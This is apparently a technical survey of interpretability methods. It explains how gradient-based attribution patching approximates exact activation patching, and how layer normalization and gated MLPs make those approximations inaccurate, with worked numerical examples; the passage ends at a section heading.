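# Architectural features that break first-order approximations in interpretability

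## Exact interventions and their gradient estimates

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of this work is localization, which means finding the internal parts of a model that produce a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers can test a part directly by changing it while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output. That takes one run per part, and a large model can have billions of parts, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. They compute the gradient of the output, which is its rate of change with respect to each internal value, and multiply it by the size of the change to that value. The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly. Five common building blocks make the response curve, level off or jump: layer normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard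 size; gated MLPs, which multiply two signals; softmax attention, which turns scores into weights; state-space recurrences, which carry a running memory along the text; and top-k routing, which sends each piece of text through only a few of many subnetworks.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each transformer block has an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer normalizes the stream, and then its attention heads move information between positions in proportions (the attention weights) that depend on the vectors. The MLP normalizes the stream again and transforms each position separately through many units called neurons. After the last block, a final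 normalization and a matrix multiplication turn the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. Errors in a gradient estimate can come from the normalization, the attention weights and the neurons, but not from the additions and matrix multiplications, which are linear.

### Activation patching

The exact intervention is called activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* as three runs of the model. The first run takes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second takes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its stored clean value. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer.

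To put a number on the effect, researchers choose a metric M, a single number read from the output. Let a be the component's activation in the run that they edit, and a + δ the replacement. The effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a),

where the model recomputes everything downstream of the component and leaves the rest as it was. The patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions answer different questions. Suppose that either of two heads is enough for the right answer. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run then brings the answer back, while removing one from the clean run does nothing.

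An intervention's measured effect is exact only for a chosen pair of prompts and a chosen metric. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice matters a good deal. In a factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, corrupting the prompt with random noise gave a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping in a similar name. They recommend swapping names and using the logit difference as the metric, for example the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The logit difference also suits a gradient estimate better than a probability does, because converting logits to probabilities adds a final nonlinear step.

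### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing the third run with a linear estimate:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient of the metric at the unpatched activation. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give a and δ for every component in the model, and one backward pass on the run to be edited gives every gradient. Each component's score is the dot product of its gradient and δ. These scores are additive, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores.

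Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four, and Nanda puts the speed-up at 30,000 times. For single neurons, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion pairs of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They rank all the components by the gradient estimate, then patch them exactly, starting from the top of the list.

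Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method from components to the connections, or edges, between them. An edge runs from the output of one component, u, to the input of a later one, v. Because v's input is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can change only the part that comes from u. The edge's score is the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient at v's input. The same three passes give the scores of all the edges in a model, including all 32,491 in GPT-2 small.

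### Where the error comes from

Suppose that the activation slides gradually from a to a + δ, and let g(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric after a fraction t of the way. The exact effect is g(1) − g(0). The estimate is g′(0), the slope at the start. If M has two continuous derivatives along the way, Taylor's theorem supplies the difference:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + R, with R = ∫₀¹ (1 − t)[g″(t) − g″(0)] dt.

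H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, and δᵀHδ is the curvature along the patch. The remainder R is the contribution from changes in curvature along the path. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound its size by L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper limit on how fast the second derivatives change with distance. The bound is only reliable if the value of L is. When they estimated L from three points on each path, the bound held for 82% of the cases they tried in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

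Here M is the whole network after the patch, so H reflects every nonlinear layer the change passes through before the output. Differentiating ∇M · δ gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ without building H. Zhang and Wang use this product to correct estimates in whole models.

For example, if M(a) = a², a = 1 and δ = 2, the metric goes from 1 to 9, so the true effect is 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order term adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and brings the estimate to 8. This is exact because the second derivative of a² is constant, which makes R zero.

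With a smaller patch, δ = 0.2, the true effect is 0.44 and the first-order estimate is 0.40, so the error falls from half of the true effect to about a tenth. If the original patch is reversed, going from 3 down to 1, the true effect is −8, but the slope at 3 is 6, so the estimate is −12. The first-order estimate therefore understates the size of the effect when patching from 1 to 3 and overstates it when patching from 3 to 1.

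### Curvature, saturation and jumps

In the example above, the slope is correct at the point where the researcher measures it but changes along the path. This curvature is the mildest of three ways the estimate can fail. The error shrinks with the square of the patch's size, and the second-order term removes most of it as long as the curvature stays roughly constant.

Curvature can still make the estimate zero when the true effect is not. Some researchers use the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs as their metric. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Before any patch it is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is also zero. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching then gives every component a score of zero. A simple example is a² at a = 0, where changing a to 2 has a true effect of 4 but a first-order estimate of 0.

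Saturation causes a similar error that is harder to correct. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises in a straight line until x = 1 and is flat after that. Moving x from 2 to 0 changes f from 1 to 0, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. The second derivative at 2 is also zero, so a second-order correction adds nothing. In the other direction, the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated change for a move from 0 to 2 is 2, twice the true change. Kramár and colleagues traced one of their two classes of false negatives (important components with small scores) to flat regions of this kind.

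The other class comes from cancellation, which magnifies errors from other sources. A component may affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is +0.05, and a 5% error in the indirect effect can put the estimated total near zero.

At a jump, the metric changes abruptly as the activation crosses a threshold. Suppose the metric M is 0 when the activation a is below 1 and 1 when a ≥ 1, and a patch moves a from 0.9 to 1.1. The true effect is 1, but the gradient estimate is 0 because the slope is zero on both sides of the threshold. Shrinking the patch does not help, because any patch that crosses the threshold has the full effect. Taylor's theorem does not apply because it requires the metric to be differentiable along the whole path.

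### Integrated gradients

If the slope at one end misleads, a natural remedy is to average the slope over the whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients to divide a network's output among its input features, such as the pixels of an image. For coordinate i of a patched activation, the formula is

IGᵢ = δᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂M(a + tδ)/∂aᵢ dt.

Its main advantage is completeness, meaning that the scores of all the coordinates add up to M(a + δ) − M(a). This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path, and it requires the function to be continuous. For example, the average slope of a² between a = 1 and a = 3 is 4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 8. In practice, a sum over a few points approximates the integral, which brings back some error. Ten points spaced 0.2 apart, starting at a = 1, give 7.6.

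| Metric and patch | Exact effect | First-order | Second-order | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a², from 1 to 3 (curvature) | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a), from 2 to 0 (saturation) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Step at a = 1, from 0.9 to 1.1 (jump) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Completeness along a component's own path makes integrated gradients as accurate as exact patching, but for a single component, computing ten gradients takes more compute than the one forward pass that exact patching needs. Integrated gradients therefore save compute only when many components share a path. Researchers have chosen that path in two ways. One, used in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), is to move internal activations in ten steps. Components can be treated together this way only if none is downstream of another, so the compute required grows with the number of steps and the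 depth of the network. In the paper's tests on the small model Pythia-70M, the plain gradient estimate was accurate for most components but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, interpolate between the token vectors of the two prompts instead, and collect the gradients for every edge at each of five steps. This takes much less computation in a deep model, but completeness then holds only for the inputs, not for a single edge. At each step every activation in the network has changed, whereas an exact patch changes one activation and recomputes only those that depend on it. Averaging over the steps still corrects for many flat regions, where a single gradient would be near zero. It also makes the KL divergence usable, because the gradient is zero only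 at the unpatched end.

### Gradient and frozen estimates

A network can be approximated linearly by taking its gradient, with or without freezing parts of it. Many layers multiply an activation by a factor that also depends on the input, such as an attention weight or a normalization scale. The ordinary gradient includes the change in both the activation and the factor, while a frozen estimate holds the factor at its current value and differentiates only the rest. In code, this is done with a stop-gradient, which makes the backward pass treat the factor as a constant.

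Freezing a factor and taking the gradient can give quite different estimates. For example, a² can be written as a × s, where s equals a. At a = 1, freezing s gives a line with slope 1, while the gradient is 2. For a patch from 1 to 3, the frozen estimate is 2, the gradient estimate is 4 and the true effect is 8. For a patch from 1 to 0, the frozen estimate is −1, which is exact, and the gradient estimate is −2. The frozen line passes through the origin and the current point, so in this example it is exact whenever the patch sets the activation to zero. The gradient estimate follows the tangent and is most accurate for small patches. The two estimates can even differ in sign. For M = a(2 − a) at a = 1.5, the gradient is −1, but freezing 2 − a gives a slope of +0.5.

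Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, compared frozen and ordinary derivatives in open-weight language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Golden froze the normalization scales, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of the activation functions, computed the matrix of first derivatives, and multiplied it by the input vectors. The product matched the model's output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. The ordinary matrix of derivatives did not reproduce the output. In the toy case, too, the frozen slope times a gives 1 × 1 = 1, the correct value of a², while the gradient gives 2. Reproducing the output at one input is no evidence about what a patch would do, and Golden notes that the match does not extend even to nearby inputs.

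Freezing has nonetheless become common. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a language model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute and froze the attention weights and normalization scales. Interactions between the substitute's features then become linear for a given prompt, which makes them easy to trace. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches the original near one point and becomes less accurate further away, and they test it by perturbing the model. They also state that freezing leaves out any influence a component has on the attention weights.

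### Measuring agreement

How good an estimate looks depends partly on the score used. Pearson's correlation r and its square R² measure how close estimates and exact effects lie to a straight line. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations use only their ranks. A relative error compares the size of the misses with the size of the effects. Zhang and Wang average the misses over the five components with the largest true effects and divide by the range of the true effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also divides the sum of all misses by the sum of all true effects. Top-k recovery counts how many of the k most important components are among the k highest estimates.

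Estimates that are exactly half of every true effect score perfectly on correlation and recovery but have a relative error of 50% under the second definition. That error is acceptable if the estimates are only used to make a shortlist for exact patching. It is a larger problem when the overall figures look good but the estimates for a few important components are badly wrong. In a test on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Zhang and Wang describe a GPT-2 head that helps detect repeated names. Exact patching ranks it 7th in importance, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so it would be left out of a top-twenty list.

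Agreement also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested two models that steer robots from camera images and written instructions. The Pearson correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is no better than chance. When directions such as "left" and "right" were swapped in the instruction, the estimates for several layers of π0.5 were close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effects were clearly negative. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause.

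Hanna and colleagues argue for another test, faithfulness, which measures how much of the original behaviour remains when all edges except the selected ones are corrupted. Circuits (sets of selected edges) found with the plain gradient and with integrated gradients both overlapped heavily with circuits that earlier researchers had found through exact interventions, but the integrated-gradients circuits were more faithful. Even exact patching scores do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because they measure each edge alone.

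In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact edge effects in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a poor fit, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and they took this to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. This is weak evidence, because with a correlation this low, an ordinary regression line has a slope of about 0.52 even when both sets of numbers are equally spread out. They found stronger evidence of overestimation by taking the edge with the most extreme estimate and moving its activation step by step from the clean to the corrupted value. The metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the final effect. The other outlying edges behaved the same way. The model has only attention layers, so none of this error came from an MLP.

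Ranking edges by these poor estimates still recovered the known circuits better, averaged over three tasks, than ACDC, an automated search that uses exact patching. Syed and colleagues suggested combining the two methods, using the gradient estimates to discard most edges and then running the exact search on the rest.

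## Layer normalization

GPT-2 Small has 25 layer normalizations, two in each of its twelve blocks and one before the logits, and a patch to the residual stream passes through every later one. Each normalization divides a vector by a measure of the vector's size, which keeps activations in a steady range and stabilizes training. The division is nonlinear because a patch changes the divisor as well as the vector. According to *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, normalization and the MLPs are the main reasons it is hard to predict how adding a vector to the stream will affect later layers, even though the stream itself is only a sum.

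For a vector x with d coordinates, the original version, LayerNorm, is

Layer normalization computes LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ and σ = √((1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε).

Here γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. Llama and many later models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and usually β:

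RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r, with r = √((1/d) Σ xᵢ² + ε).

RMSNorm's scale r is the root mean square of the coordinates. Only the division by σ or r can make a gradient estimate wrong. The other steps are linear apart from an added constant and can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices. The calculations below therefore drop γ and β and use RMSNorm, with x̂ = x/r for the normalized vector. They also apply to LayerNorm once the mean is subtracted from both the vector and the patch.

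### The Jacobian

The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Without ε, r² = |x|²/d, where |x| is the length of x. Differentiating both sides gives ∂r/∂xⱼ = xⱼ/(dr), and the quotient rule then gives

∂(xᵢ/r)/∂xⱼ = Iᵢⱼ/r − xᵢxⱼ/(dr³),

where Iᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Since dr² = |x|², the whole matrix is

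J = (1/r)(I − xxᵀ/|x|²).

The first term, I/r, divides a patch δ by the current scale, which is all that a frozen estimate does. The second term corrects for the change in scale by using the matrix xxᵀ/|x|² to subtract the part of the patch that lies along x. The gradient estimate of the change in the normalized vector is therefore δ⊥/r, where δ⊥ is the part of the patch perpendicular to x, while the frozen estimate is δ/r. The exact change is (x + δ)/r′ − x/r, where r′ is the scale after the patch.

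The part along x disappears because it changes only the vector's length, which normalization discards. Nanda calls layer normalization a "particularly thorny" nonlinearity and compares it to projecting a point in the plane onto a circle. Moving the point slightly towards or away from the centre doesn't change its projection, but moving it sideways does.

### Worked patches

Suppose a patch sets the whole vector to zero, so δ = −x. The normalized vector goes from x̂ to zero, a change of −x̂. The patch lies along x, so the gradient estimate is 0. The frozen estimate is −x/r = −x̂, which is exact.

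Now suppose the patch doubles the vector, so δ = x. The scale doubles too, so the normalized vector stays the same. The gradient estimate is again 0, which is now exact, but the frozen estimate is +x̂.

The gradient does not distinguish between the two patches because the normalized vector hardly changes until x is almost zero. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a starting scale of 1, shrinking x to 1% of its length leaves the normalized vector at 95% of its original size. Nearly all of the change comes in the last hundredth of the path, so in practice it behaves like a jump, and integrated gradients would need points there. Ten gradients at evenly spaced points, from the full length of x down to a tenth of it, add up to about 0.1% of the true change.

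Most patches change only part of the vector. Setting the first coordinate of x = (3, 4) to zero reduces the length from 5 to 4, and so the scale from 5/√2 = 3.536 to 4/√2 = 2.828. The normalized vector goes from (0.849, 1.131) to (0, 1.414), a change of (−0.849, 0.283). The gradient estimate removes the part of the patch (−3, 0) that lies along x, which is −0.36 × (3, 4) = (−1.08, −1.44). This leaves (−1.92, 1.44), and dividing by the original scale of 3.536 gives an estimated change of (−0.543, 0.407).

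| Patch | Exact change | Gradient | Frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to 0 | −x̂ | 0 | −x̂ |
| x to 2x | 0 | 0 | +x̂ |
| (3, 4) to (0, 4), first coordinate | −0.849 | −0.543 | −0.849 |
| (3, 4) to (0, 4), second coordinate | +0.283 | +0.407 | 0 |

The frozen estimate is exact for the first coordinate because zero divided by any scale is zero. It predicts no change in the second coordinate, which the patch does not touch, but that coordinate's normalized value rises by a quarter because the scale has fallen. The gradient has the right sign but the wrong size for both coordinates.

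Which estimate is better depends on how the rest of the network uses the normalized output. If the metric is the sum of the two coordinates, the true change is −0.566, and the frozen estimate of −0.849 is closer than the gradient estimate of −0.136. If the metric is the first coordinate minus the second, the true change is −1.131, and the gradient estimate of −0.950 is closer than the frozen estimate of −0.849. For a small patch, the gradient is clearly better. Moving only a tenth of the way, from (3, 4) to (2.7, 4), changes the first normalized coordinate by −0.057, compared with estimates of −0.054 from the gradient and −0.085 from the frozen scale.

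### Large and small patches

Nanda compared attribution patching with exact patching in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the name that appears only once. Attribution patching gave good estimates for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but bad ones for the first MLP and for patches that replaced the entire residual stream at a position.

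Part of Nanda's explanation is normalization. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, so replacing it barely changes the scale. It is also likely to be almost perpendicular to the stream, because unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions nearly always are. In GPT-2 Small, where the stream has 768 coordinates, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. The Jacobian then removes almost nothing, and the gradient, the frozen estimate and the exact change all roughly agree. This agreement depends on the size of the patch relative to the stream, so the output of an early layer can be a large patch because few other components have added anything yet.

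A patch that replaces the whole stream x with x′ changes it by δ = x′ − x, and the −x term lies exactly in the direction in which the derivative is zero. If x and x′ have the same length and a cosine similarity of k, the exact change is x̂′ − x̂, but the gradient estimate is x̂′ − kx̂. For example, suppose the patch comes just before the final normalization, and the metric is −3 in the corrupted run and +3 in the clean run. The exact effect is 6, while the gradient estimate is 3 + 3k, which is 5.7 if k = 0.9 and only 3 if the vectors are perpendicular. If x′ is instead 1.5 times as long as x, the estimate grows by the same factor, but the exact effect is still 6.

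Nanda had expected these patches to work almost perfectly near the end of the network, where little besides the final normalization remains, and blamed LayerNorm when they did not. The calculation supports this explanation if the two streams differ a lot in direction or length, but much less if they are similar. Comparing heads with whole streams does not establish that LayerNorm is the cause either, because a patch to the whole stream is also a larger change for every later attention layer and MLP, so it would be harder to estimate even without normalization.

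### The LN-rule

Nanda suggested freezing the normalization scale, which is justified as long as the model does not use the scale itself to compute something. Researchers had already done this in relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass a score backwards from output to input, layer by layer, under rules meant to preserve the total.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, began with a simple method called gradient × input, which gives each coordinate the score xᵢ × ∂M/∂xᵢ. They proved that in LayerNorm the total score of the inputs equals the total score of the outputs multiplied by

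ε/(Var(x) + ε),

where Var(x) is the variance of the coordinates. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, only about a thousandth of one percent of the score gets through. They call this relevance collapse. It is the zeroing example in another form. The total of gradient × input is minus the gradient estimate for setting x to zero, and the gradient predicts that zeroing x does nothing.

The LN-rule freezes 1/σ, so LayerNorm becomes a linear map that subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number, and the total score stays the same. Implementing the rule requires only a stop-gradient on the standard deviation, with gradient × input run as usual. The same approach works for RMSNorm, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes, and there it replaces the Jacobian with I/r.

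Ali and colleagues tested the rule on nine classification datasets, including film reviews, tweets, handwritten digits and molecules. For text, they started with blank tokens and filled in the real words from highest score to lowest. A good ranking makes the probability of the correct class rise quickly, which gives a larger area under the curve. Averaged over the nine datasets, this area was 0.728 for plain gradient × input and 0.777 with the LN-rule. A similar rule that freezes the attention weights reached 0.737 by itself, and the two rules together reached 0.783, so most of the gain came from the LN-rule.

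These results concern the ranking of input features in classifiers. A method can rank words well and still poorly estimate the effect of replacing one internal activation with another. Keeping the total score constant makes sense when dividing up an output, but it is no reason to expect an accurate estimate for a patch, as the doubling example shows. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applied the LN-rule to patching and got estimates closer to exact patching than the ordinary gradient's, but it also changed the rules for several other kinds of layer.

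### Direct logit attribution

Interpretability researchers also freeze the final normalization in direct logit attribution, a quick way to see which tokens a component favours. Because the final residual stream x is a sum of component outputs, fixing the scale makes each logit a sum as well, in which every component has its own share. For a component with output c, the share is

DLA(c) = W c/r,

where W is the matrix that turns the normalized stream into logits. The true direct effect is the change in the logits when c is taken out of the final stream, while the outputs of all other components stay as they were. Removing c changes the scale from r to r′, so

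DE(c) = W [x/r − (x − c)/r′].

Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

DE(c) − DLA(c) = W (x − c)(1/r − 1/r′).

This is the contribution of everything except c, multiplied by the change in 1/r. The error can be large even when the scale barely changes, because the other components usually supply most of the logit. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, one head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing that head lowers the scale so that r/r′ = 1.02. The remaining 9.5 grows by 2% to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the head contributed only 0.2 and the scale changed by the same amount, the logit would fall by 0.004, and the head would appear to have almost no effect.

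The error is proportional to what the other components contribute, so it also depends on the metric. A 2% change in scale shifts a logit difference of about 3 by about 0.06, and a single logit of 10 by about 0.2.

### Self-repair through the scale

When researchers ablate a head, replacing its output with something uninformative, the logit of the correct token often falls by less than the head's direct logit attribution. This is called self-repair because later components seem to make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, expected later heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of it, but they also found self-repair when they ablated heads in the last layer of Pythia models. The attention layer and MLP in each Pythia block run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head.

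They measure self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct logit attribution. In the example above, that is −0.31 − (−0.5) = 0.19. The normalization's part in this follows from the same algebra:

change in logit = (r/r′ − 1) × original logit + (r/r′) × change in the head's attribution.

If the ablation makes the scale smaller, r/r′ is above 1, and the first term raises a positive logit.

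To see how often this happens, they ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on a million tokens of text and kept the 2% of tokens where the head's attribution was highest. When they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, its average output, or zeros, the ratio r/r′ was above 1 on 90.66%, 98.75% and 100% of these tokens respectively. Most ratios were between 0.96 and 1.06, but a few percent of a large logit can equal a head's whole contribution. Replacing another last-layer head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had contributed positively to it.

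Rushing and Nanda explain the smaller scale geometrically. When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably do too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the length.

It is hard to say how much of self-repair comes from normalization. For heads in several models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B, "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" adds up the changes in the contributions of later heads and MLPs and attributes the rest of the self-repair to the normalization scale. It puts the scale's share at around 30%, but describes this both as a share of all self-repair and as a share of the head's direct logit attribution, which can be very different. If a head's attribution is 1.0 and total self-repair is 0.6, of which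 the scale supplies 0.3, then the scale accounts for 50% of the self-repair but 30% of the attribution.

The calculation behind the figure uses the attribution. It limits each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were too extreme to average, and it covers only the 2% of tokens where each head matters most. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the effect is real, not as a precise measurement.

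Self-repair through the scale is part of the true effect of an ablation, so exact patching includes it. Only methods that freeze the scale introduce an error by leaving it out. The ordinary gradient includes it to first order, which should capture most of it when the scale changes by a few percent. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalization during ablations, or at least not replacing activations with zeros. Freezing makes the ablation agree better with direct logit attribution, but the experiment then measures the head's effect with the scale held fixed.

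### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm's nonlinearity from the model itself. They replaced the standard deviation σ in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text, and continued training so that the other weights could adapt. Heimersheim (2024) had already done this with GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. The later study extended it to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

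Removing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so Baroni and colleagues removed them one at a time, first those before the MLPs, then those before the attention layers, and then the final one. For GPT-2 Small, they did this between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step training run, with about 524,000 tokens per step. They also added a term to the training objective to discourage large differences in σ between positions.

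One study compared three versions of GPT-2 Small: the original, a version without LayerNorm, and a control trained for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The control separates the effect of removing LayerNorm from the effect of extra training. On a filtered set of text, the cross-entropy loss (a measure of prediction error) was 2.790 for the original, 2.811 for the control and 2.876 for the LayerNorm-free model. Removing LayerNorm therefore made the model only slightly worse.

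For every attention head, they then compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average size of the error by the average size of the true effect.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error of direct logit attribution | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Further training, LayerNorm kept | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
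| LayerNorm removed | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The zero was guaranteed, because a fixed scale makes r and r′ equal and the two formulas identical. In the original model, freezing the final scale, a routine step in interpretability work, misestimates the direct effects of heads by about half their size on average.

The study also includes a case where a model does use the scale to compute something. Confidence neurons in the last MLP write large vectors that favour no token. These vectors lengthen the residual stream, which raises the scale, shrinks all the logits and makes the prediction less confident. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This raised the loss in the original model but did not change it in the version without LayerNorm.

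A frozen estimate assigns such a neuron no effect, but the gradient can capture its effect. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the neuron wrote the 4, and the metric is the first normalized coordinate. Removing the neuron raises that coordinate from 0.849 to 1.414, an increase of 0.566. The gradient estimate is +0.543 and the frozen estimate is 0.

Baroni and colleagues also expected removing LayerNorm to make attribution patching more accurate. They tested this on 480 IOI prompts, patching the residual stream before each block, where Nanda had found the estimates to be worst. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the LayerNorm-free model's total from the control's, so a positive difference would mean that removal had helped. The average difference over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement. They concluded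 that other nonlinearities probably limit the method, and their blog post with the same title as the paper points to softmax and the MLPs.

This is the most direct evidence against Nanda's explanation, but it covers one small model, one task and one kind of patch. The other weights also changed during removal, so the experiment tests whether a network that has adapted to working without LayerNorm is easier to approximate. It does not measure how much error LayerNorm causes in the original network, where freezing rules can help. The 2026 conference version has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and the team did not finish its attempt to repeat the removal on Pythia models.

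A simpler removal procedure could make it easier to test other models. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes one that gradually turns the normalizations into fixed linear maps, all at the same time instead of layer by layer. By default it keeps the final normalization, so direct logit attribution would still be inexact in the resulting models.

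## Gated and multiplicative MLPs

When Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate, they named the MLPs as one likely source of the remaining error. The ordinary MLP in GPT-2 and Pythia computes

MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

where x is the normalized residual stream at one position and φ is a curved function that acts on each neuron separately. GPT-2 uses GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

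Most recent language models use a gated MLP instead, which projects the input in two ways and multiplies the results. Llama and Qwen use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses GeGLU:

SwiGLU(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

GeGLU(x) = W_down [GELU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)].

SiLU(z) = zσ(z) is similar to GELU but uses the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a single neuron, let z and u be its coordinates of W_gate x and W_up x, and let g = SiLU(z) be the gate. The neuron's activation is gu. If z is far below zero, g is close to zero and the neuron passes on almost nothing, regardless of u. If z is large and positive, g is close to z, so the activation is approximately zu, a product of two linear functions of the input.

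### The missing term

Suppose that a patch changes g by Δg and u by Δu. Multiplying out (g + Δg)(u + Δu) and subtracting gu gives the exact change:

Δ(gu) = uΔg + gΔu + ΔgΔu.

The derivative of gu is u with respect to g and g with respect to u, so the gradient estimate of the change in gu is uΔg + gΔu. This omits ΔgΔu, which is nonzero only when both factors change, so the estimate is exact if the patch changes just one.

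For example, suppose g rises from 1 to 3 and u from 2 to 5. The product goes from 2 to 15, so the true change is 13. The gradient estimate is 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7, and the missing term is 2 × 3 = 6. If the patch is reversed, the true change is −13 and the gradient estimate is 5 × (−2) + 3 × (−3) = −19. The missing term is still +6.

If a patch sets both factors, g and u, to zero, Δg = −g and Δu = −u. The true change is −gu, but the gradient estimate is −2gu because it counts the whole product once for g and once for u. If g instead doubles and u halves, the product stays the same, but the gradient estimate is +gu/2.

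The error depends on how much both factors change. If g and u each grow by a fraction p, the true change is (2p + p²)gu and the first-order estimate is 2p × gu. If both grow by 10%, the estimate is about 5% too small. If both fall by half, the estimate is a third too large, and if both fall to zero, the estimate is twice the true effect.

Taking the gradient halfway along the path removes this error. The factors there are g + ½Δg and u + ½Δu, so the estimate is

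(u + ½Δu)Δg + (g + ½Δg)Δu = uΔg + gΔu + ΔgΔu,

which is the exact change. In the example, the midpoint is g = 2 and u = 3.5, and the estimate is 3.5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 13. A second-order correction is exact too. The only nonzero second derivative of gu is the mixed one, which equals 1, so ½δᵀHδ = ΔgΔu. All third derivatives are zero, so there is no remainder. But both methods take extra computation for each component, whereas relevance propagation changes only the rules of the usual single backward pass.

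### The Half-rule

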